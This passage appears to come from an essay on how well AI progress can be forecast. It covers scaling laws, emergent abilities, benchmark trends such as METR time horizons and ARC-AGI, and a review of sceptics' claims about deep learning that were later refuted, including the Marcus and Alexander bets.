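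GPT-3, which OpenAI published in mid-2020, was the first big test. It had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, but its basic design was much the same. Its loss roughly continued the earlier trend. It could also do a surprising amount without further training. When a user put a few examples of a task into the prompt, GPT-3 would often complete a new case correctly.

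Arithmetic was a striking case of abrupt improvement. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), on a test of adding three-digit numbers, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Someone who had seen only the two smaller models might have forecast 20% or 30% for the largest, and could have defended a much lower figure.

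The average loss would not have helped, because very little of the text on the internet consists of sums. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to an addition problem, and the model's loss on those tokens drops from 5 to almost zero. The average loss falls by about 0.000005, which is too little to see on a chart. A scaling law can therefore predict the average loss to two decimal places while the model goes from failing at a particular skill to being competent at it.

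GPT-3 also failed at some tasks that larger models of the same kind later managed. In the Word in Context test, a model judges whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the network's design or its training goal might be to blame, and proposed a design that reads text in both directions. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's PaLM later did clearly better than chance with about eight times the compute and without the redesign. The scaling hypothesis was right about this test, even though the people who knew GPT-3 best had proposed a different solution.

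### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts the company made before the model finished training. The first was of the model's final loss on OpenAI's own computer code, which wasn't in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast, made shortly after the main run began, was very accurate.

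The second prediction concerned HumanEval, a set of problems in which a model has to write a short program that passes tests. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. For each group, it extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that succeed, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The report shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very close. The predictions for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

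This was a success in forecasting an ability, though a fairly limited one. The method works only where small models sometimes succeed, since otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. It can predict how quickly models will improve at a task they already sometimes complete, but not when they will first complete one. OpenAI also published its forecasts together with the results, so outsiders have to take the company's word for when it made them.

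OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend and did well. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 had scored among the bottom 10% of candidates and GPT-4 scored around the top 10%. OpenAI's report mentions no advance forecast of that jump.

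### Are sudden abilities real?

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They list dozens of examples. In one, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing on a benchmark covering 57 school and professional subjects, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

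Some techniques follow the same pattern. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps helped with mathematical word problems only in models trained with about 10^23 operations or more. A researcher who tried this on small models would have had good reason to drop the idea.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that abilities seem to emerge suddenly because of how researchers score the models' answers. If a test gives no credit for a partly correct answer, steady improvement can fail to raise the score until the answers are fully correct. Scoring the same answers with a more gradual measure makes the jump disappear.

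A small improvement in accuracy per step can greatly increase a model's success rate on a long task. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, any mistake ruins the result, and mistakes at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task with probability 0.9^30, or about 4%. At 97% per step it succeeds 40% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 74% of the time.

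Wei's team had partly anticipated this objection. On six tasks, they found that the probability models gave to the right answer rose even while the models' scores were still near chance, but this didn't let them predict when the scores would jump. They also pointed out that jumps occur on tasks where a model only has to choose a category, so all-or-nothing scoring of long answers can't fully explain them.

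*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces one difficulty in forecasting multiple-choice scores to the probability that a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the right one a probability of 30%. If it gives each of the others about 23%, it answers correctly. If it gives one of them 40%, it answers wrongly, even though its confidence in the right answer hasn't changed. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting how the model will divide the remaining probability among the wrong options.

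*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even on gradual measures. This is a further difficulty for the mirage explanation, because it suggests that at least some jumps don't come from the scoring.

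Schaeffer's team is probably right about many of the famous graphs, but this helps a forecaster less than one might hope, because people usually care about the harsh measure. A customer who orders a program wants one that runs, and 29 correct steps out of 30 are of little use to her. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) observes that how much partial success should count depends on what one means by mastering a task. To predict the harsh measure from the gradual one, a forecaster needs to know roughly how many steps the task takes, whether the model can detect its own mistakes, and, very precisely, how accurate it is per step. In the example, 96% accuracy per step gives a success rate of 29% and 98% gives 55%, so an error of one point either way around 97% changes the forecast a great deal.

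### Can anyone forecast task scores from scale?

Several teams have tried to forecast scores on particular tasks from the loss, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to fit well on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to use, had no visible trend, or got worse as the models improved.

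The trend could also depend on details that seem unimportant. Lourie's team compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and on three the groups' results had clearly different shapes. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one group's scores went up and down while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups' setups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even change which of two training sets looked better.

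The 39% figure comes from one collection of tasks and a strict test of regularity. Some irregular tasks may just need better measurement. A reading test seemed to have no trend in one group's results because the models' losses were too similar, but the trend was clearer in the other group's results, which covered a wider range of losses. The authors compare the situation to the early days of neural networks, which were hard to train until people learned how.

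Other work is more encouraging, at least under controlled conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites results in which accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when the rest of the recipe stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a similar finding that models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even when their designs differ, as long as they learned from the same data.

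Companies usually change both the data and the training that follows the initial training on text between one flagship model and the next. This later training can bring out abilities that the model already had in some form, so two models with similar compute may have very different scores. The forecasts work best when everything else is held fixed, which is easier to arrange in a laboratory than to find in the history of commercial models.

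*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses deep learning itself to make the forecast, with a network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. But it needs some earlier accuracies as input, and these provide little information when every existing model fails the task completely.

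van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a clever way around the problem of zero scores. They gave the models part of a worked solution, so that even small models got some problems right. Accuracy rose smoothly as the hints grew longer, and a longer hint acted much like a larger model. The team fitted one formula to both hints and size, then used it to predict how a larger model would do with no hint at all.

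This reduced the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3 across several model families and three benchmarks, two of mathematics and one of very hard questions from many fields. The ordinary method sometimes failed badly. In one case, it used results from two small models to predict that a larger one in the same family would score nearly 100% on a mathematics competition, but the true score was 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 percentage points.

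In another test, the team let a stronger model influence the choice of each token as a kind of hint. Using models trained with at most 10^20 operations, they predicted the score of a model trained with a thousand times as many to within 3 points. That model scored 25.9% on primary-school mathematics problems. Much of that precision depended on training several copies of the small models from different random starts. With only the original copy at each size, the average error across their forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

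The method seems to be a real advance on what OpenAI could do in 2023, because it covers problems that small models never solve unaided. Still, the team was predicting how existing models would score on benchmarks with written solutions, and only one of the model families had been built for studying scale. The method also needs a stated task, since nobody can write hints for an ability that nobody has thought of testing. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) adds that earlier forecasting methods had not been tested on graduate-level science and olympiad programming, the kind of benchmark for which people now most want forecasts.

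### Trends across many tasks

Another option is to measure progress over many tasks instead of single ones. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. Because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, the index can compare models that are too far apart in ability for any one test. In the index's arbitrary units, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

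In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. A later Epoch analysis, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The recent rate has been steady, but a forecaster would have missed the change in 2024. Extending the older rate of about 8 points a year from GPT-4 would have given a score of about 154 in September 2026, which is 13 points too low, or almost a year's progress at the present rate.

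METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a more intuitive unit. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-4's was about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's was about three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

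The growth looks exponential, but estimates of its speed vary a lot. In its January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), found 4.2 months using a stricter 80% success threshold. In March, METR also corrected its calculations, which cut its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. With a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% cut delays a forecast by only about a month.

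The choice of doubling time matters far more. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every seven months would give a horizon of about three working weeks two years later. Doubling every four months gives about 19 weeks, and doubling every 89 days gives more than a year and a half. All three figures come from slopes that somebody has seriously proposed. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* expects the recent pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, takes up a sizeable share of compute. (Whether compute and data can keep growing is a separate question.)

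METR can no longer measure the best models well enough to settle the matter. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because METR's current set has too few tasks of that length. Any benchmark becomes hard to measure with once models have nearly mastered it, but this one produces the trend that people cite most often when they forecast AI progress.

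Even a forecast based on seven years of data can fail within months. One group of researchers measured time horizons for models that must answer without first writing out any reasoning. The group's median forecast, based on results from 2019 to April 2026, was that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Within months, the group tested GPT-6 Astra, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model's horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra scored near the top of the group's test, but even the lowest value the group considered plausible was 8 minutes, which is above the forecast for 2028.

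Overall progress is still easier to forecast than progress on a chosen task, because averaging smooths out the surprises. If models master each of a hundred tasks suddenly, at a date nobody can predict to within three years, the number mastered may still rise fairly steadily. An insurer can likewise predict how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Averaging doesn't smooth out a change that affects many tasks at once, and the arrival of reasoning models may partly explain why both trends steepened after 2024.

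In June 2022, a forecaster had good grounds to expect much better image generators within a few years, but she could not have used a scaling law to predict when one would correctly draw a red cube on top of a blue one. She would have had even less basis for predicting when a machine would meet Marcus's standard of cooking competently in a stranger's kitchen. Epoch's index and METR's horizon cover only the tasks in their test sets, and neither has ever included that one.

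## Which claims that deep learning would fail have been refuted?

Critics of deep learning have often named tasks that they said machines would fail, and machines have since done many of them. The table below lists nine such claims. In each case, an identifiable person or organisation made the claim in public, the task was definite enough for other people to check, and a system that depends on a deep network has since done it. Because the table includes only refuted claims, it can't show how often sceptics are wrong.

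| Who and when | The claim | Deadline | What happened | What did the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 1997 | "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" | About 2097 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 | Networks joined to a search program |
| Hector Levesque, computer scientist, 2011 | Only a program with common sense could solve certain pronoun puzzles | None | A program got 90.1% right in 2019 | Network alone |
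| Rémi Coulom, Go programmer, 2014 | "I think maybe ten years" until a computer wins without a handicap | About 2024 | AlphaGo, as above | Networks joined to a search program |
| Gary Marcus, 2018 | Deep learning "currently lacks a mechanism" for learning abstract ideas from a definition | None | GPT-3 used newly defined words in 2020 | Network alone |
| Gary Marcus, 2020 | GPT-2 failed at simple sums and deductions, so it was time to "consider investing in different approaches" | None | Chatbots handled his examples by mid-2025 at the latest | Network alone |
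| Yann LeCun, 2022 | No model trained only on text would learn that an object moves with the table it stands on | None ("never") | Chatbots answered correctly by 2023 | Network alone |
| Vitor, a blog commenter, 2022 | Drawing a scene exactly as described "seems AI-complete to me" | June 2025 | GPT-4o drew all five test scenes by June 2025 | Network alone |
| Terence Tao, mathematician, 2024 | Hard FrontierMath problems would "resist AIs for several years at least" | Several years | GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a harder set in September 2026 | Network that could run code |
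| ARC Prize, early 2026 | The number of moves needed to solve new games "would remain a dividing line between humans and AI" | None | GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than a typical person in September 2026 | Network with software that managed its memory |

Some of these people weren't sceptical about deep learning in particular. Coulom and Tao were estimating how long any program would take, and Levesque was proposing a test.

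### Go and the pronoun puzzles

Go was hard for computers because a player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, and because nobody could write a good rule for judging who is ahead. Wei recalls in *Notch one more for computers* that the New York Times printed its estimate that computers might need a hundred years to win at Go two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess. Sixteen years later, Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a five-time Japanese champion, with a head start of several stones. When a reporter asked Coulom in 2014 how long a computer would need to win without a head start, he guessed ten years and added that he didn't like making predictions.

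Less than two years later, *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) announced DeepMind's program, which had already beaten the European champion. In March 2016 the program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. Coulom knew as much about computer Go as anyone, and his guess was sensible for programs like his own, which relied on search. AlphaGo added deep networks that could judge a position. The ImageNet results of 2010 and 2011 would have misled a forecaster in much the same way.

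Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had also predicted that it would take about ten years, but he said so in 2007, so he was roughly right about the date. He was wrong about the method, because he expected brute-force search to succeed.

Levesque's puzzles, called Winograd schemas, test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Grammar doesn't settle which is meant, so a reader seems to need some knowledge of trophies and suitcases. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to do better than guessing got 57.1% right in 2018. A year later the language model RoBERTa, with some extra training on such puzzles, got 90.1%, about as well as people do.

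Critics accepted this result. Marcus co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a review of the test's history, with Kocijan, Davis and colleagues. The meaning of the defeat is less clear. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* takes the view that weaknesses in the test let programs pass without human-level intelligence. Researchers have suggested making the program explain each answer, but then somebody has to judge the explanations, and the original test was attractive because marking it took no judgement. Levesque's assumption failed whether programs acquired common sense from text or passed without any.

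### New words, simple sums and a moved table

Marcus's 2018 critique, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, lists ten limits of deep learning, starting with its need for huge amounts of data. As an example, Marcus invented the word "schmister" for a sister over 10 and under 21. A person who hears the definition once can immediately say whether she has any schmisters, but the networks of the time learned from thousands or millions of examples. Two years later, OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words, and it used the words sensibly in sentences. This is easier than working out who counts as a schmister, but GPT-3 still learned the words from their definitions. Marcus had written that deep learning "currently" could not learn this way, so his claim was probably true when he made it.

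In January 2020, Marcus collected more basic failures by GPT-2. When told that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield, GPT-2 did not reliably conclude that Peter loves Susan. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) that GPT-2 also failed to add 2 and 1, and that Marcus declared that scaling had failed. Larger models of the same general kind now handle all of these tasks easily.

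LeCun made a bolder claim on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He said that a model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it, because everyone knows this already and so no text explains it. By 2023, OpenAI's chatbots gave the right answer. They also correctly predict what happens to a cup when a waiter moves the tray. Learning from LeCun's own example, which was on the internet by then, wouldn't explain this. Apparently text contains enough descriptions of spilled drinks and pushed carts for a model to work out the rule without anybody stating it.

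### ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

The computer scientist François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to be easy for people and hard for deep learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old ones helps little. Language models improved only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% in December 2024. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, released a harder version in 2025, and Marcus was still citing poor scores on it that summer. In ARC Prize's *Results*, the best score on that version is 95.8%, by GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

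ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games, but the best AI system scored about 0.5% at launch. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (the software around the model).

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. This difference affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best Standard score at maximum effort. OpenAI had noticed this effect earlier (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3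 benchmark*, 2026).

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. Like for like, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months.

The Standard figure is the right one for comparing models, but 99.9% seems fair for judging whether AI can do the task at all, because the Provider Adapter contains no knowledge of the games and only lets the model remember its own thoughts, as a human player does. Other companies have since caught up. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. These later scores are probably best compared with the 99.9%, because the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts runs on either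 harness and the score listed for GPT-6 matches its Provider Adapter run.

ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even after it could finish the games. To set a human baseline, it tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level. On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than this baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize reported that its hypothesis had failed, but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games are closed and predictable, unlike the world.

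The weaker models' results are a reason for caution. In October 2026, an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. A different harness might have raised the ARC-AGI-3 score, but anyone who had taken the first two scores as proof of a general ability to handle new problems would have expected a much better result on the third test.

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In 2024, Tao looked at some of the hardest and thought AI would be unable to solve them for several years. Epoch added a harder group, Tier 4, in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* reports that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, less than two years after Tao's estimate.

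Those two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. But the corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of Tier 4 problems had been faulty, and no model could score on any of them, the best 2025 score on the sound problems would still have been under 10%.

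### A bet on five pictures

Most of the claims in the table had no agreed test. The bet between Scott Alexander and Vitor did have one, but it also shows how much trouble remains even when people agree on a test.

In June 2022, DALL-E 2, then new, was bad at compositionality, which means combining parts in the right relations to each other. Alexander asked it for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right, all on a green table. It drew spheres, cubes and the right colours, but mixed up what went where. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most such problems, and expected them to go away with "a few months of future research". Vitor replied that DALL-E 2 failed because it lacked a real internal model of the world. He called the problem "AI-complete", meaning it would take something like full human intelligence to solve, and offered to bet.

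They agreed on five pictures:

- a library scene in stained glass, in which a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven holds a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space who is holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands

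On 1 June 2025, the best image model available would get ten tries at each of five pictures. Alexander would win $100 if the model got every detail right in at least one try for at least three of the pictures. If the bettors disagreed, Gwern Branwen would judge. Because some models refused to draw people, robots could take the place of people in the pictures.

Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He gave DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion no points, Google's Parti two and Google's Imagen three. Parti got a third picture right on its eleventh try, one more than the bet allowed. Google had announced Imagen in May 2022, before the bet, so Alexander thought the problem was probably already solvable when Vitor called it AI-complete.

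Alexander's readers objected that the Imagen pictures didn't match their descriptions, and Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, tested the pictures. It first asked its workers to guess the descriptions from the pictures. Nobody mentioned lipstick, a cathedral, a farmer or a bell on the llama's tail. Then ten workers judged each picture against its description. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. The workers split five to five on the llama, because the supposed bell looked like a globe, and rejected the rest. The company's founder, Edwin Chen, expected AI to succeed soon, but he ruled that the bet was still open, and Alexander accepted this.

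In December 2022, Metaculus asked forecasters whether a model would satisfy Chen within the next year (*In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality*, 2022). The community prediction, from 85 forecasters, was 90%. The forecasters were wrong, but only by one picture. When Chen's team tested DALL-E 3 and Midjourney in January 2024, DALL-E 3 did better, but it got only the cat and the farmer right. The llama still had no bell on its tail, the raven had no key, and the astronaut wasn't quite holding the fox.

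Judges kept disagreeing as the models improved. In December 2024, a forum user gave Google's Imagen 3 four out of five. Alexander gave Imagen 3 pictures from the same month three out of five, because the raven picture wasn't stained glass and the fox still had no lipstick. On 1 June 2025, a reader ran the five descriptions through OpenAI's GPT-4o, which got all of them right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

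Alexander was right that image models would improve enough within three years, but wrong about the few months. His account doesn't show whether scale alone caused the improvement. GPT-4o was a different kind of image generator from DALL-E 2, so the bet is better evidence for his three-year prediction about these pictures than for the claim that scale alone was enough.

### Marcus's objection

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result of the bet but denied that it meant much. The five descriptions had been public for three years, so a company could have trained its model on them or on similar pictures. If it had, success on them would show little about compositionality in general.

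He asked GPT-4o to draw five figures on a stage, in order: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child with a donkey in its arms, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found that GPT-4o couldn't quite draw a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth.

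Memorised answers can't fully explain the improvement. Marcus himself reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which wasn't one of the five. After the bet, another user changed the shapes and colours in one of Marcus's 2022 examples, and OpenAI's image generator correctly drew a purple sphere on a red block on a blue block. These are informal tests by two people, but a model that had only learned the five famous pictures would have failed them.

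Marcus's description was also longer. Suppose a model gets each detail right 80% of the time, independently of the others. A picture with five details then comes out right 33% of the time, and the model has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A picture with ten details comes out right 11% of the time, and the model is more likely than not to fail four times in a row. The same model could therefore satisfy Alexander's rules and fail Marcus's test.

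Some details must be harder than others, so length doesn't explain everything. A model with 80% accuracy on every detail would have had less than a 1% chance of getting all five of Alexander's pictures right on the first try, as GPT-4o did. In the first attempt that Marcus describes, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. All three mistakes were in the number of parts, and each brought the figure or object closer to its usual form. He doesn't list any mistake about who was carrying what, which is the kind of relation DALL-E 2 used to get wrong.

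GPT-4o had therefore largely learned to connect the right objects to each other, but it could still fail when an object had an unusual number of parts or a description was very long. Marcus is right that this falls short of mastering compositionality. He also predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models. That prediction is still open, but to make it testable he would need to say how many minutes of searching count as easy.

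### Marcus's 2022 essay, statement by statement

Marcus's March 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, has become the usual example of a failed sceptical prediction, mainly because of its title. He had already suggested in 2018 that deep learning was approaching a wall, and mentioned a similar warning from 2012. But much of the 2022 essay describes the systems of the time or argues for combining neural networks with symbolic methods, and parts of it have held up.

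Marcus's suggestion that scaling might already be near the point of diminishing returns has been refuted. He based it on models larger than GPT-3 that did no better on some measures of truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. A year later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which Marcus called "one more huge advance" in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, an assessment from early 2025. He thought there had been no comparable leap since. But the best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 41 points since GPT-4, so it is hard to argue that GPT-4 was the last large advance.

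His statement that deep learning on its own struggles even with arithmetic was fair in 2022, but it no longer holds. By July 2025, language models were writing proofs at the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad. His examples of poor common sense are also out of date. Given a story about someone adding a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker was dead, a mistake current chatbots don't make.

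Other claims by Marcus have held up. He wrote that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, and that getting better at predicting words is not the same as comprehension. It is hard to forecast particular abilities from loss, which supports both claims. He doubted that scale would be enough without new techniques, and reasoning models were trained with a new technique. No robot can yet do the job of Rosey, the cartoon housekeeper he used as a benchmark, and he was right that no radiologist had lost a job to deep learning by 2022.

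His most important point that still holds is about reliability. He wrote that deep learning works best when rough results will do, and that it isn't good enough where one error can kill someone. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports a test from November 2026 in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and financial reports. By OpenAI's count, GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts, so it failed at least once on more than a third of them. Its average accuracy per attempt must be between 62.5%, if it always fails the same questions, and about 91%, if it is equally likely to fail any question.

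That is useful, but an analyst still has to check the answers. The result comes from one benchmark with no human score for comparison, so it can't show that a person would do better. The evidence on hallucination, meaning invented facts, is weaker. On its main measure, a legal benchmark in the same article gives no marks to any work that contains a serious factual error, such as an invented citation. This suggests that its designers still consider such errors a problem, but it doesn't show how common they are. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reports that outside evaluators doubt whether high test scores reveal how reliable Astra is.

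The remaining statements are too vague to test. Marcus wrote that machines were a long way from genuinely understanding human language, and that deep learning would turn out to be only a tiny part of trustworthy AI, but he gave no test that a machine could pass for either claim. The "wall" in the title is also vague. If it means that progress stops, the title was wrong, but if it means that deep learning alone won't produce AGI, the question is open.

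Marcus graded the essay in March 2024 and marked almost every line "still true" or "pending". He said he would have softened the title slightly to make clear that progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all. His grading was generous. For example, he wrote that driverless cars still had no commercial rollout, when Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. In his 2025 assessment, he admitted that he hadn't anticipated in the essay how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might work.

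### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus has since accepted a more exact test. At the end of 2024, he made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. It extends the list of five tasks that Marcus had offered to Musk, dropping the cook and adding six others. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of these ten:

- follow a new film, and answer questions about it
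- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
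- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Unless Brundage valued the publicity or the good cause, he should have accepted only if he thought he had at least a 91% chance of winning. Marcus could take the bet even if he thought he would probably lose.

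Three of the ten tasks involve prize-winning work, so Brundage needs at least one of them to win, even if AI manages the other seven. Several of the other tasks require work without errors, which is where Marcus's 2022 essay has held up best. ARC-AGI-3 makes the video game task look achievable, though its games are much simpler than commercial ones. Metaculus has a question on who will win, and forecasters there have separately put the chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements will happen before 2030 at 97%.

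### Evidence from old systems

The two sides often draw different conclusions from the same failure, partly because the system that failed is already out of date. In his 2018 critique, Marcus cited an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested networks that answered questions about a paragraph. When they added one irrelevant sentence to the paragraph, average accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus also cited Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who found that recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, failed badly when they had to combine familiar words in new ways.

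Those results were recent, and he was right to use them. But researchers at Google had published the transformer in June 2017, and it soon replaced recurrent networks in language models, so a finding about recurrent networks was weak evidence about later language models.

Samuel Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, described the general problem in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022). One of his main examples was the Jia and Liang experiment, which researchers kept citing as evidence of a weakness in current systems although newer models did much better on it. Bowman thought such underclaiming was harmful because people who believe AI is weaker than it is won't prepare for its effects. His remedy was mostly careful wording. He wanted researchers who report a failure to say which system failed and when, and not to present it as a fact about neural networks in general.

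Some delay is hard to avoid, because researchers need months to test a model and publish the results, and outsiders often can't use the best model at all. When Vitor made his bet, the public evidence came from DALL-E 2, and Google had not released Imagen. Marcus's 2022 essay relied heavily on GPT-3, which was almost two years old. His claims about GPT-3 were mostly accurate, but he and many of his readers mistakenly treated them as evidence of what deep learning could never do.

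### Who gets the credit for a hybrid?

Some of the most famous successes combined deep networks with older methods, and both supporters and critics of deep learning cite them as evidence for their views. AlphaGo's networks suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, while tree search, a method dating back to the 1950s, examined possible continuations. Marcus argued in Nautilus that neither search nor deep learning alone would have been enough for Go, but Silver and Hassabis credited machine learning in the full title of their announcement.

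In 2017, DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero, a stronger successor to AlphaGo, with and without search, which helps show how much search and the network each contributed. On a rating scale like the one for chess players, it scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 with its network alone. The AlphaGo that beat the European champion scored 3,144, and the version that beat Lee Sedol scored 3,739. Crazy Stone, which searched without a deep network, scored about 1,900.

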